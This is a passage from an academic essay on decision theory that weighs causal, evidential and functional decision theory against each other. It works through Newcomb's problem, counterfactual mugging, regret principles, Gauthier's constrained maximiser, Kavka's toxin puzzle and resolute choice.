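For example, if the light is on and she pays, the predictor must have expected her to pay, and in that case the light is on only if the box contains the cheque. Paying looks better whether the light is on or off, so she knows that she will pay if she looks. But before looking, she can see that this would lose her $2,000 on average. She prefers to spend $2,000 to avoid looking and then take the box for free, for an average net loss of $1,000. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

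Wells concludes that this version of the argument is sound and refutes EDT. It doesn't work against FDT. Neither the agent's policy nor her decision function affects the coin, and paying for the box always costs $3,000, so a follower of FDT takes the box for free and does as well as a follower of CDT. EDT fails here because its followers reevaluate the act after the observation and abandon the policy they preferred beforehand, as they do in transparent Newcomb.

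Weatherson reports Ahmed's reply that the two agents don't start in the same position, since one knows she will later follow EDT and the other knows she will later follow CDT. Weatherson answers that this objection would also rule out the original argument, because the agents in Newcomb's problem have different beliefs about their situation too. The one-boxer expects the opaque box to be full, and the two-boxer expects it to be empty.

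Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a prisoner whose captors will torture him if a coin has landed tails. A red light is evidence of tails. When he sees one, he can pay $1 to make sure the light is red in any later round, after which he will forget what he has seen. Paying makes a red light less informative, and so leaves him less confident that he will be tortured, but it doesn't affect the coin. They argue that EDT recommends paying for this better news, while CDT and FDT recommend against it, although FDT agrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem.

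An earlier case from Frank Arntzenius is less successful. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90 per cent of their games. Before each game, an agent must bet on one team, and a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet.

| Bet | If the bet wins | If the bet loses | Average if she always makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees | gains $1 | loses $2 | gains $0.70 |
| Red Sox | gains $2 | loses $1 | loses $0.70 |

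EDT recommends the Red Sox whether she hears that she will win or that she will lose, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. Arntzenius concluded that followers of EDT lose money in the long run, while followers of CDT bet on the Yankees and make money.

Wells reports Ahmed and Price's reply that Arntzenius mixes two standpoints. Before the predictor speaks, betting on the Red Sox does worse, but EDT doesn't yet recommend it. Afterward, EDT does recommend it, but by then it does better, because among people who have heard the same forecast, those who bet on the Red Sox always end up $1 ahead of those who bet on the Yankees. The reply shows that EDT's advice is consistent with EDT's own standard at each moment. But it doesn't answer the objection of someone who ranks policies in advance, because always betting on the Yankees is still worth $1.40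 more per game than always betting on the Red Sox.

CDT's advantage is also less secure than Arntzenius thought. Suppose a follower of CDT hears that she will lose her bet, and she expects to bet on the Yankees. She should then conclude that the Yankees will lose, which gives her a reason to switch to the Red Sox. Once she expects to bet on the Red Sox, she has a reason to switch back.

Weatherson's own case avoids this instability. An agent sees how a fair coin lands and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon, who can't see the coin but has predicted her policy, then tries to guess how it landed. If her announcement gives him no information, he guesses at random. Her payoffs, in units of utility, are as follows:

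| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone should say "Up" on heads. On tails, EDT recommends "Down", because the demon will have predicted this and guess tails, which gives a follower of EDT 44. If she said "Up", he would guess at random and she would average 34. Followers of EDT therefore average 42 over the whole game. Gallow's version of CDT recommends "Up" on tails as well, because "Up" creates 12 units of wealth and "Down" creates 4. The demon then learns nothing on heads either, and its followers average 127.

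As in counterfactual mugging, what the agent would do on one side of the coin affects her payoff on the other. Saying "Up" on both sides is the best policy, so an agent who chooses her policy in advance also gets 127. But Weatherson notes that Gallow's theory recommends this policy only by coincidence. If we replace the 400 with any amount between zero and 60, saying "Down" on tails becomes the better policy. Gallow's theory still recommends "Up", because it ignores the payoffs for heads once the coin has landed tails. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't consistently use the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. He leaves open whether defenders of FDT can, since FDT takes account of what would have happened on heads.

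### Should an experiment vary the act or the theory?

Greene compares decision theory to testing a medicine. A researcher varies the treatment, keeps other factors the same and sees what happens to the patients. Decision theorists can do the same in thought experiments, but they first have to decide what to vary.

| What we vary | What we hold fixed | Opaque box B | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
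| The act | Everything the act doesn't cause | Both boxes win | Both boxes win |
| The act | Only what the act gives no evidence about | One box wins | Both boxes win |
| The decision theory | Everything the theory doesn't cause | One box wins | One box wins |

The rows match the recommendations of CDT, EDT and FDT. But the experiment in the last row involves only ordinary causation, because when an agent adopts a theory before the predictor examines her, the theory causes the prediction. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept all three results and disagree only about which experiment measures rationality.

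Greene says that each experiment should start when the thing we vary can first have effects. Varying the act therefore puts us at the ex post standpoint, after the predictor has filled the boxes, while varying the theory puts us at the ex ante standpoint, before she has made her prediction. Greene prefers to vary theories, because it would be odd if being rational held people back once we had removed the effects of false beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck. Wells could reply that Greene hasn't removed the effects of unequal opportunities, and Greene could answer that these are among the effects of the theory he is testing.

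Greene's experiment doesn't always support FDT. Greene says that if the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, we learn about whatever produced the agents when we compare one-boxers with two-boxers, not about how rational they are. FDT would still recommend one-boxing as long as the predictor had modelled the agent's reasoning.

He also requires an experiment to be "theory-extensional", meaning its conditions for reward and punishment must not essentially refer to the theory the agent uses. We can't learn how well CDT works from a demon who kills everyone who follows it, just as we can't conclude that a flu treatment is ineffective because somebody poisoned the patients who took it. This rule excludes Schwarz's dinner but allows both versions of Newcomb's problem, since the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent would take.

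### What makes a problem fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares similarly call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. A problem is unfair if a mind reader pays people for following EDT. It is also unfair if she pays people now because they would two-box in Newcomb's problem, since that is a different dilemma. A comment on *contra heighn contra me contra heighn contra me contra* traces the idea to an earlier paper on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT.

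A problem can be fair in this sense without giving every agent the same opportunities, just as a race can have one set of rules and still give some runners a head start. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT whenever a problem is fair and the agent's beliefs are accurate. They say they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses.

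Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that they can't define fairness exactly. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes anybody who makes the same choice as the copy. Fiona always loses, because the copy chooses whatever she chooses, while Carl might win. The punishment depends only on what the players do, so the game seems to satisfy the definition, but it is plainly unfair to Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to compare her result with Carl's in a game where he has to choose differently from a copy of himself. They don't know how to find the corresponding game for every problem, or whether there always is one.

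Schwarz objects that even the informal definition isn't neutral, because it doesn't specify what it means for the outcome to "depend" on behaviour. If "depend" means that behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means that behaviour makes a difference to the outcome, causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the opaque box. Schwarz sees a reading on which FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, though not all, but he calls that reading "tailored to FDT".

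Greene's rule partly answers this objection. Forbidding payoffs that refer to an agent's theory favours nobody, and it is enough to admit Newcomb's problem. But the rule only determines which problems to include. We still have to decide whether to compare acts or theories within them, and FDT wins only if we compare theories.

### Procreation and the punishing environment

Schwarz gives two examples in which FDT's followers seem to do worse. In one, somebody punishes them by offering them only bad options, while offering followers of CDT great ones. An engineer who expected this would be wise not to build an FDT agent. But somebody could just as easily punish followers of CDT. Greene's rule and the definition in Yudkowsky and Soares both exclude this case. Excluding it makes sense if we want to know which theory recommends better decisions, but it wouldn't help the engineer choose which agent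 to build.

The other case, Procreation, is harder to exclude. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have existed, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. He should therefore have children according to FDT, but not according to CDT, since he already exists.

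*Defending Functional Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, values life at $1,000,000 without children and $100,000 with them, and assumes that the father's choice matches FDT's recommendation 99 per cent of the time. A follower of FDT calculates that having children is worth 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000 and that having none is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. He therefore has children and is miserable, while a follower of CDT with the same kind of father has none and enjoys a life worth $1,000,000.

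The post objects that the two sons face different problems, because the father's choice depends on the same function as the son's only if the son follows FDT. If the father had followed CDT, followers of CDT would be the ones who probably never existed. The post proposes a fairer version in which the father followed the same procedure as the son. A follower of FDT then expects $99,000 and a follower of CDT expects $10,000.

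A reader of Schwarz's post objects that the father wouldn't have had the same reason to have children, since his own existence wasn't at stake in the same way. Schwarz answers that the son only needs some reason to believe that his father faced the same choice.

Greene's rule doesn't exclude Procreation as Schwarz wrote it, because the story refers to the father's theory, not the son's. Procreation resembles the game with the copy of Fiona, in which somebody else's behaviour matches the agent's only if the agent follows FDT. We could exclude both by forbidding any problem in which another person follows a named theory, but that would also exclude many ordinary problems in which an agent deals with someone who follows FDT.

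Rewriting the story doesn't settle the matter either. A reader of the LessWrong post objected that the son in the fairer version already exists, so he has nothing to gain by having children. Greene's experiment would support the reader, since the father chose before the son could adopt any theory. The fairer version favours FDT only if we start the comparison before the son is born and count the sons who never existed.

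## Does regret after the observation count against a policy?

Comparing agents is difficult because different agents end up with different options. Regret seems to avoid this problem, since it compares what an agent did with what she could have done instead. An agent who pays Omega after the coin lands tails, or leaves $1,000 beside a full box, may immediately wish she hadn't. Critics could treat that wish as a sign that her policy was bad.

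### Three things called regret

An agent who regrets something may wish she had acted otherwise, given what she knew at the time, or wish she had been a different kind of agent, or only wish for better luck. The table shows how much richer or poorer three agents would be if each wish came true. The two-boxer is playing the original Newcomb's problem and has just found box B empty.

| Agent | If she had acted otherwise | If she had been the other kind of agent | If her luck had been better |
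|---|---|---|---|
| Paid Omega after tails | $100 richer | $100 richer | $10,100 richer |
| Refused Omega after tails | $100 poorer | $100 poorer | no different |
| Took both boxes, found B empty | $1,000 poorer | $989,000 richer on average | $1,000,000 richer |

The figures for acting otherwise are calculated as a causal decision theorist would calculate them, with the coin and the contents of the box held fixed. A functional decision theorist would calculate them differently.

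The agent who paid wishes the coin had landed heads, but wishing for better luck doesn't mean an agent chose badly. The agent who refused can't even blame bad luck, because Omega would have given her nothing on heads.

The two-boxer has good reason to wish she were a one-boxer. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky quotes a reply on her behalf from James Joyce, a causal decision theorist. Joyce's two-boxer, Rachel, admits that she would have been better off as the kind of person who leaves the $1,000, like her friend Irene. But she says she is wishing for Irene's options, not endorsing Irene's choice. Yudkowsky answers that a rational agent never envies somebody else's "mere choices", so his advice to Rachel is to "just do the act you envy".

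That advice doesn't help Rachel if the box is already empty, since copying Irene would then leave her with nothing. But Irene had better options only because of what the predictor expected her to choose, so Rachel can't fully separate the options from the choice. Yudkowsky's rule gives less support to paying Omega. Once the coin has landed tails, Carl has no reason to envy Fiona, who is $100 poorer. He would envy her only if he compared the prospects they had before the toss.

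### Regret without new information

Critics of FDT could use a stricter criterion, that an act is irrational if the agent, with no new information, immediately wishes she had done otherwise. Pruss (2025), in *An immediate regret principle*, considers a similar criterion, that a decision is irrational if merely learning that you have made it makes it rational to regret it. He points out that this favours two-boxing, because someone who has just decided to take one box can still see the $1,000 she is giving up.

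The condition about new information matters because buying insurance often leads to a kind of regret. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her house will burn down this year. A fire would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, and full cover costs $500. She buys it in January, since going without has an expected loss of $1,000. In December the house is still standing, and she is $500 poorer than she would have been without cover. If she now wishes she had kept the money, it is because she has learned since January that the house didn't burn down, so under the criterion her regret doesn't count against her decision.

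An insurer could instead send out bills in December, and only to people whose houses are still standing. He can't enforce the bills, but in January he predicts who would pay and covers only those people. A policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.999 × $500 = $499.50, so it is as good a deal as ordinary insurance. But a homeowner who gets the bill already knows that her house didn't burn down and that she will get nothing for her money. Counterfactual mugging has the same structure. Defenders of paying Omega can therefore compare their policy to insurance, but they can't say that handing over the $100 is like paying a premium in January.

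The criterion has its own problems, though. Pruss imagines that you can take only one of two opaque boxes, and that a predictor has put $1,000 in the box she expected you not to take. If she is right 60 per cent of the time, you should value whichever box you choose at $400 and the other at $600. You will regret either choice, as with Gallow's two doors. Pruss is inclined to think that the principle is false rather than that both choices are irrational.

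In slides for a talk, Joyce (2009) states a weaker principle that avoids this result. If you know you will regret an act, the principle forbids it only if there is an alternative you wouldn't regret. It therefore permits choosing either of Pruss's boxes. But paying Omega is still irrational if we hold the coin fixed, because an agent who refuses has nothing to regret.

### Arntzenius's reflection principle

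The most developed argument from regret compares an agent's desires at two times. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, starts from a maxim he names after the singer Edith Piaf, that nobody who is rational makes a decision she can already tell she will regret. He makes this precise with a principle called Desire Reflection,

Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X)),

where Des₁(X) is how desirable X is to you now, Des₂(X) is how desirable it will be to you later, and E₁ is your present expectation. So you should desire something now as much as you expect, on average, to desire it later. You may know that your tastes will change from bananas to oranges overnight. But you shouldn't want somebody to bring you a banana for tomorrow's lunch if you know that tomorrow you will want them to bring an orange.

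Arntzenius relies only on a weak version, which forbids violations that arise merely from conditioning on new evidence. He defends it by imagining a friend who shares your beliefs and values, then learns something but isn't allowed to tell you what it is. You should listen to that friend's advice, and your better-informed future self is like that friend.

EDT violates even the weak version. Mary faces a small Newcomb's problem with $1 in an open box and either $10 or nothing in a closed one. The predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. She types her choice into a computer. Before anyone acts on it, she will see what is in the closed box, but by then she won't be sure what she typed. If Mary follows EDT, she beforehand values taking only the closed box at $9 and taking both at $2. After she looks, those values become $10 and $11 if the closed box holds the $10, or $0 and $1 if it is empty.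 She knows in advance that, whatever she sees, she will hope she typed "both".

A follower of CDT has no such reversal. If she thinks the closed box is full with probability *p*, she values taking it alone at 10*p* and taking both at 10*p* + 1. Seeing inside changes *p* to one or zero, but on average the two values are the same as before. EDT differs because it uses the probability that the box is full *given each act*, and the average of that probability after an observation can differ from its value before.

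Arntzenius also mentions transparent Newcomb, where he calls people who leave the smaller prize "insane", but he doesn't apply his principle to policies. We can apply it to an agent who ranks policies by expected utility and conditions on what she sees. In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying is worth −$100 to her after tails and $10,000 after heads. The average is $4,950, which is what the policy was worth before the toss, so she satisfies Desire Reflection even though she will regret the policy half the time. Before the toss, like the homeowner in January, she knows only that she *may* regret her decision.

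In transparent Newcomb, the same agent violates the principle. Before looking, she values Fiona's policy far more highly than Carl's, but she can foresee that she will never prefer it once she has looked. The two problems differ because her policy affects what she sees in transparent Newcomb but doesn't affect how the coin lands.

This result doesn't count against Fiona, however. She doesn't condition on the full box when she compares her options, so her ranking is the same before and after she looks, and she satisfies Desire Reflection trivially. Arntzenius says that the dispute is partly about what "desirability" amounts to, so his principle can't exclude her way of measuring it. A critic would first have to show that her ranking should change when she sees the money, which is what she and the critic already disagree about.

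### Can it be rational to do what one will regret?

Schwarz argues in *Desire Reflection* that the principle is false anyway. A $1 lottery ticket gives Mary a 50 per cent chance of winning $1,000. Without a ticket she has a 0.01 per cent chance of winning through an administrative error. She should clearly buy one. Later, having forgotten whether she did, she learns whether she won. Whatever the result, she will hope that she didn't buy a ticket, since she would then be a dollar richer, and she was certain all along that she would end up hoping this.

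Mary's hope takes the win for granted, although she probably won because she bought the ticket. Fiona can similarly object to anyone who takes the full box for granted and tells her that she wasted $1,000. The causal decision theorist will answer that buying a ticket causes people to win, while leaving the $1,000 doesn't cause the box to be full. The cases do differ in this way, but Mary's regret plays no part in establishing that causal difference.

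Robert Williams makes a related point in *Regrets?* (2009). Someone who has forgotten what she did in Newcomb's problem may reasonably hope that she took one box, then hope that she took both once she learns what was in them. If a better-informed future self were always an authority on what to want, she would also be an authority on what to hope for. Defenders of Desire Reflection therefore need to explain why the desires that guide action must satisfy it when hopes need not. Williams finds the idea illuminating but can't see what the explanation would be.

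CDT also sometimes violates Piaf's maxim. Arntzenius describes Johnny, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is. Not pressing it is worth 0. He thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that he is a psychopath, so pressing has an expected value of 8.9. But if he learned that he was going to press it, he would raise that chance to 90 per cent, and the expected value would fall to −89. (Arntzenius gives −80, which is a slip.) If he decides not to press, he becomes certain that he isn't a psychopath and wishes he had decided to press.

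Arntzenius concludes that Johnny should keep deliberating until his beliefs about what he will do are stable, at which point he thinks he has roughly a one in ten chance of pressing. Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, agrees that deliberation should reach a stable point, but he thinks CDT already requires this. He also rejects the maxim. On his view, an agent who foresees regretting an act should avoid it only if learning about the regret lowers the act's expected utility now. For example, if an expert warns you that you will deeply regret eating a certain chilli pepper, you shouldn't eat it, because you have learned that it is painfully hot.

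In Joyce's main example, an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10, missing him is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. She may have a brain lesion that makes people more willing to shoot and also makes them miss. After considering everything, including her own inclinations, she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that she has the lesion. Shooting is then worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0, the same as not shooting. She knows she will regret either decision, because deciding to shoot is evidence that she has the lesion and deciding not to is evidence that she doesn't. Joyce says she may do either, because she can't be sure that her regret will be warranted, meaning that she would still feel it if she knew all the relevant facts. She thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that regret about shooting would be warranted, and a 75 per cent chance that regret about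 not shooting would be.

The agent who pays Omega can't defend herself this way. She already knows how the coin landed, so her regret is certain to be warranted by CDT's measure. But Joyce's account implies that this regret is no further reason to fault her choice. By the same measure, paying was already $100 worse than refusing before she paid, and the difference is the same afterwards.

### Do FDT agents avoid regret?

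Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents "avoid making decisions they will immediately regret". Whether this is true depends on how we work out what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Suppose Fiona has just taken a full box and left the $1,000 behind. If we imagine her taking both boxes with the same contents, she would have had $1,001,000, so she should regret her choice. But if we imagine her decision function giving a different output, the box would probably have been empty and she could have expected only $11,000, so she has nothing to regret.

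Yudkowsky and Soares object that two-boxing avoids regret only if we imagine changing the agent's act without changing her decision function, and that this just restates CDT. By the same standard, their own claim about regret restates FDT.

The claim offers little reassurance in mechanical blackmail either. Suppose Fiona gets one of the mistaken letters, refuses to pay and is about to lose $1,000,000. By FDT's standard, she should still be glad she refused, because refusing is the cheaper policy on average. The same conclusion would follow from that standard however badly things turned out.

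Carl can be just as content with his choice. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine meeting him as he leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000, having faced a perfect predictor. He says he is glad he took both boxes, because he would have left with nothing if he had taken one. They object that he is imagining a perfect predictor making a mistake. But they admit that Fiona's reasoning also involves an impossibility, since she imagines seeing something other than what she saw.

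Their claim is stronger in a problem called Death in Damascus. Death has perfectly predicted which city an agent will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. The agent can stay in Damascus or spend $1,000 fleeing to Aleppo. Whichever city Carl chooses, he will think he could have survived by choosing the other, so he regrets his decision by his own measure. Fiona assumes that Death would have predicted either choice, so she stays, saves the $1,000 and has no regrets.

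FDT doesn't always protect its followers from this kind of regret, though. Suppose Johnny follows FDT, and being a psychopath is related to pressing the button as the lesion is related to smoking, so whether he is a psychopath doesn't depend on the output of his decision function. He will then hold fixed the probability that he is a psychopath when he compares his options, as a follower of CDT would. Once he learns that he has decided to press, he will have the same reason to wish he hadn't.

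### Regret in advance

Defenders of FDT could reverse the criterion and call an act irrational if the agent wishes beforehand that she were going to do something else. Carl seems to fail this test. Before the predictor examines him, he wishes he were going to leave the $1,000, and he would bind himself to leave it if he could. As Schwarz says, nobody disputes that you should commit to one-boxing if you get the chance before the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares think the correct theory should endorse its own use, but they report that some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that a rational agent's advice to herself can change over time.

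In the original Newcomb's problem, Carl stops wishing he were going to take one box as soon as the predictor has finished, even though he hasn't yet acted or seen inside box B. He can explain why his wish changes. Before the prediction, becoming a one-boxer would cause the predictor to fill the box, but afterwards it would only cost him $1,000. His advance regret shows that a different policy would have been better at the earlier time, which he never denied. In counterfactual mugging he doesn't have the wish at all, because he hears about the game only after the coin has landed. We have to imagine what he would have wanted if somebody had told him sooner.

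Advance regret is more damaging to EDT in Wells's game with the light. Weatherson notes that the follower of EDT will later make a choice that everyone, judging from her position at the start, considers bad. She would pay not to see the light, because seeing it would lead her to pay for a box she could have had for free, and that later payment causes her loss. Carl, by contrast, loses nothing by taking the extra $1,000, and the loss he regretted in advance comes entirely from the prediction.

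Regret is therefore most informative when an agent fails by their own standard, as Carl does in Damascus, although Joyce would deny that even this makes his choice irrational. In transparent Newcomb, neither Fiona, who leaves the $1,000, nor Carl, who takes it, has regrets by their own standard. We could count regret against either of them only by applying a standard that he or she rejects.

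## Does a good policy make the acts it requires rational?

Carl agrees that, before the predictor examines him, he would do well to become someone who leaves the $1,000. Fiona concludes that leaving it is rational. To get from his claim to hers, we need another premise, that if it is rational to adopt a disposition (a settled tendency to follow some policy), it is rational to act on it when the time comes. Without a bridge principle of this kind, the ex ante arguments support Fiona's policy but don't show that her act in front of the full box is rational. Philosophers were already debating the principle in the 1980s, mostly in connection with promises.

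### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to show that self-interested people have reason to keep their agreements even when breaking them would pay. The prisoner's dilemma is the hard case for this view. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* describes two bank robbers who can each give evidence against the other. If neither does, both serve two years. If both do, they serve 11 years each. If only one does, he serves one year and his partner serves 12. Each robber saves a year by giving evidence, whatever his partner does, so two purely self-interested robbers serve 11 years each.

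Suppose the two prisoners have agreed to stay silent. A "straightforward maximiser", in Gauthier's terms, breaks the agreement if breaking it is better for him. A "constrained maximiser" keeps it with anyone he expects to keep it too. Gauthier thinks people can partly see through one another, so others will often refuse to cooperate with a straightforward maximiser.

Suppose your partner is a constrained maximiser who always recognises another one and sees through a straightforward maximiser with probability *t*. In Andreou's numbers, you serve two years if you are constrained. If you are straightforward, you serve 11 years when he sees through you and one year when he doesn't, for an average of 1 + 10*t* years. So being constrained gives you a shorter sentence on average if *t* is above 10 per cent.

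McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, observes that this advantage comes from the opportunities a constrained maximiser gets rather than the choices he makes. Fiona gets the opportunity to take a million dollars in the same way. Reputation doesn't explain the advantage, because a constrained maximiser will cooperate with another one even in the last round of a series, when he has no later rounds to protect his reputation for.

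As MacIntosh summarises the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to become a constrained maximiser because no other practical option brings as much utility in dealings with similar people, and once you have this disposition, it is rational to act on it. Carl can accept that it is rational to acquire the disposition, since becoming a constrained maximiser causes other people to cooperate, but he has no reason yet to accept that it is rational to act on it.

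### Rational irrationality

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) argues that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In a case he takes from Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. Even if he opens it, the robber may kill them all to avoid being caught. The man therefore takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it, knows what it does, and realises that threats are now useless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, so the bridge principle implies that burning the manuscripts is rational too, even though it achieves nothing because the robber was already convinced.

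A defender could answer that the drug stops the man from reasoning, whereas Fiona thinks clearly. This reply doesn't apply to Parfit's other example, in which two people live on a desert island and each can tell what the other intends. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, so he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer is in the same position as an FDT agent who has received a mistaken blackmail letter.

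According to Parfit, Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. Gauthier later restricted the principle to dispositions the agent still has reason to think have made her life go better. In Parfit's revised story, ignoring threats once saved the man's life, and a rescue party has just landed. The restricted principle still implies that he should keep the coconut and die.

Parfit thinks Gauthier would have to retreat further, to dispositions that benefit the agent at the time she acts. But that version doesn't support keeping promises, because being trustworthy benefits people while they are negotiating an agreement and often stops benefiting them when they have to honour it.

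The table shows which of these versions of the bridge principle support the act that FDT recommends in each problem, assuming that the agent acquired a disposition for that problem alone.

| It is rational to act on a disposition if ... | Full box: leave $1,000 | In the city: pay the driver | After tails: pay Omega | Bomb in Left: take Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the agent had good reason to acquire it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
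| acquiring it has made her life go better | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| having it now makes her life go better | No | No | No | No |

FDT's defenders need the version in the top row, which Gauthier gave up. The middle row matches a common intuition, that you should pay for a benefit you have received but needn't pay for one you never got. But its verdicts depend on how broadly we describe the disposition. Suppose Fiona's disposition is to follow FDT in general, and it has already earned her a million dollars. It has made her life go better even after she pays Omega $100, so on this version she should pay.

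Gauthier also argued that we would be better off accepting his view of rationality. An early version of his argument started from the standard theory, on which an act is rational if it is expected to be best for the agent, and claimed that this theory itself recommends switching to his. Parfit reports an objection from Shelly Kagan. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two conflict. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what it recommends. The same objection applies to anyone who argues that FDT is correct because followers of CDT would choose it for problems they will face later. Those followers may have an excellent practical reason to become functional decision theorists, but that isn't evidence that FDT is true.

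### The toxin puzzle

In Parfit's cases, the person has already acquired the disposition. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) asks whether a rational person could acquire it. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by 10 a.m. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. The contract rules out hypnosis and outside incentives, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

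You would happily be ill for a day for $1 million. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You can see this tonight, so you expect not to drink and therefore don't intend to. Kavka concludes that you can't form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty, because people base intentions on their reasons for acting. The $1 million gives you a reason to intend to drink, but no reason to actually drink. He compares intention to belief, since people also can't believe something just because they would profit from believing it.

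Gauthier thought a rational person could win the money. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka’s Toxin Puzzle*, reconstructs his argument, which compares whole courses of action:

| Course of action | Result | Can you plan it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intend to drink, then drink | $1 million and a day of illness | Yes |
| Don't intend to drink, and don't drink | Nothing | Yes |
| Intend to drink, then change your mind | $1 million | No |

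You can't plan to change your mind, because if that is your plan, you don't intend to drink. The best course you can plan therefore includes drinking, and Gauthier concludes that drinking is rational. He adds that you should reconsider only if carrying out the plan would leave you worse off than if you had never made it. Drinking still leaves you nearly a million dollars better off than that, so on his view you should drink.

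Levy replies that the best course can contain an irrational act. Gauthier judges a course by comparing its result with that of the alternative. Levy says we should judge drinking the same way, by comparing it with not drinking, and drinking then brings a day of pain and no benefit. Gauthier claims that people who stick to good courses do better overall, but Levy points out that this can be true even if some of the acts in those courses are irrational. Levy is right that Gauthier needs a further argument. But Levy's comparison isn't neutral either, because it holds the money in the bank fixed, as someone judging ex post would.

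Followers of FDT can win the $1 million. Suppose you know yourself well enough that you can intend to drink the toxin only if you would drink it tomorrow. Your decision function's output for tomorrow afternoon then also determines what the scanner detects tonight. Fiona would compare $1 million and a day of illness with nothing, and would drink. She knows this tonight, so she can intend to drink. Carl knows that he wouldn't drink, so he can't form the intention and gets nothing.

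### Resoluteness

McClennen, who defends what he calls resolute choice, holds that once an agent has adopted a good plan, she prefers the act that carries it out, even if she would prefer another act's outcome when considered apart from the plan. A resolute agent therefore does not act against her preferences. He argues that it can be useful, and therefore rational, to have preferences that vary with context in this way. On this account, if Fiona has planned to leave the $1,000, she most prefers to leave it.

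This removes the conflict inside Fiona, but only by applying the bridge principle to her preferences. Parfit could ask why a useful preference must be rational, as he asked about useful dispositions. Fiona also cannot value keeping to her plan for its own sake, because in the test cases she cares only about the money.

Andreou begins with a puzzle about commitment in general. It seems redundant if you prefer what you have committed to, and irrational if you don't. But people do badly without it in some everyday cases. For example, a man wants to be as trim as he was when he got married. One bite of a brownie makes at most a trivial difference to how he looks, so he is always better off having the next bite and starting his diet later. After enough bites, he has missed a goal that mattered to him more than all the bites together. He isn't short-sighted, since he cares equally about every stage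 of his life.

He could use a precommitment device, which removes an option or attaches a large penalty to it. Andreou notes that people may not have a suitable device available, and that someone who procrastinates may also put off setting one up. An alternative is resoluteness, which Andreou defines as a willingness to stick to a plan even if you believe it conflicts with your current preferences. If resoluteness can be rational, a rational person doesn't need a device.

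Some of the arguments Andreou surveys are about reconsideration. It can be rational not to reopen a settled question, and someone who doesn't reopen it will carry out her plan. That may apply to the man with the brownies, but it doesn't apply to Fiona, who looks at a full box, thinks about what to do and still leaves the $1,000. Other arguments are about the benefits of procedures for deliberating, rather than of acts, and their conclusion is that it is rational to act on a beneficial procedure. These apply to Fiona, but they depend on the bridge principle.

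Andreou suggests that the contrast between procedures and acts may be too simple, because what someone is doing at a given moment usually extends beyond that moment. Andreou thinks that if we evaluate both as wholes, or both as they unfold through time, we won't get conflicting answers about which alternative is best. Fiona and Carl could accept this and still disagree, since she would evaluate both as wholes and he would evaluate them as they unfold.

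Resoluteness also requires an earlier plan. The hitchhiker has one if he sincerely agrees to pay the driver. But someone who first hears of Omega's game after the coin has landed tails has no plan to stick to, and FDT still recommends paying. So even if McClennen were right about resolute choice, FDT's defenders would need a further argument.

### Binding and Satan's Apple

Causal decision theorists can blame some of CDT's worst results on the agent's inability to bind herself, that is, to commit irrevocably to a later act. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) defends CDT in this way using a case called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within a finite time. Eve can eat any finite number of pieces without penalty, but if she eats infinitely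 many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns utilities to the outcomes in this case. The first piece, half the apple, is worth 1/2 to Eve, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. Expulsion is worth −10.

| Pieces Eve takes | Her utility |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The first | 0.5 |
| The first ten | about 0.999 |
| All of them | −9 |

Suppose that taking one piece has no influence on whether she takes any other. When Satan offers her a piece, she reasons as follows:

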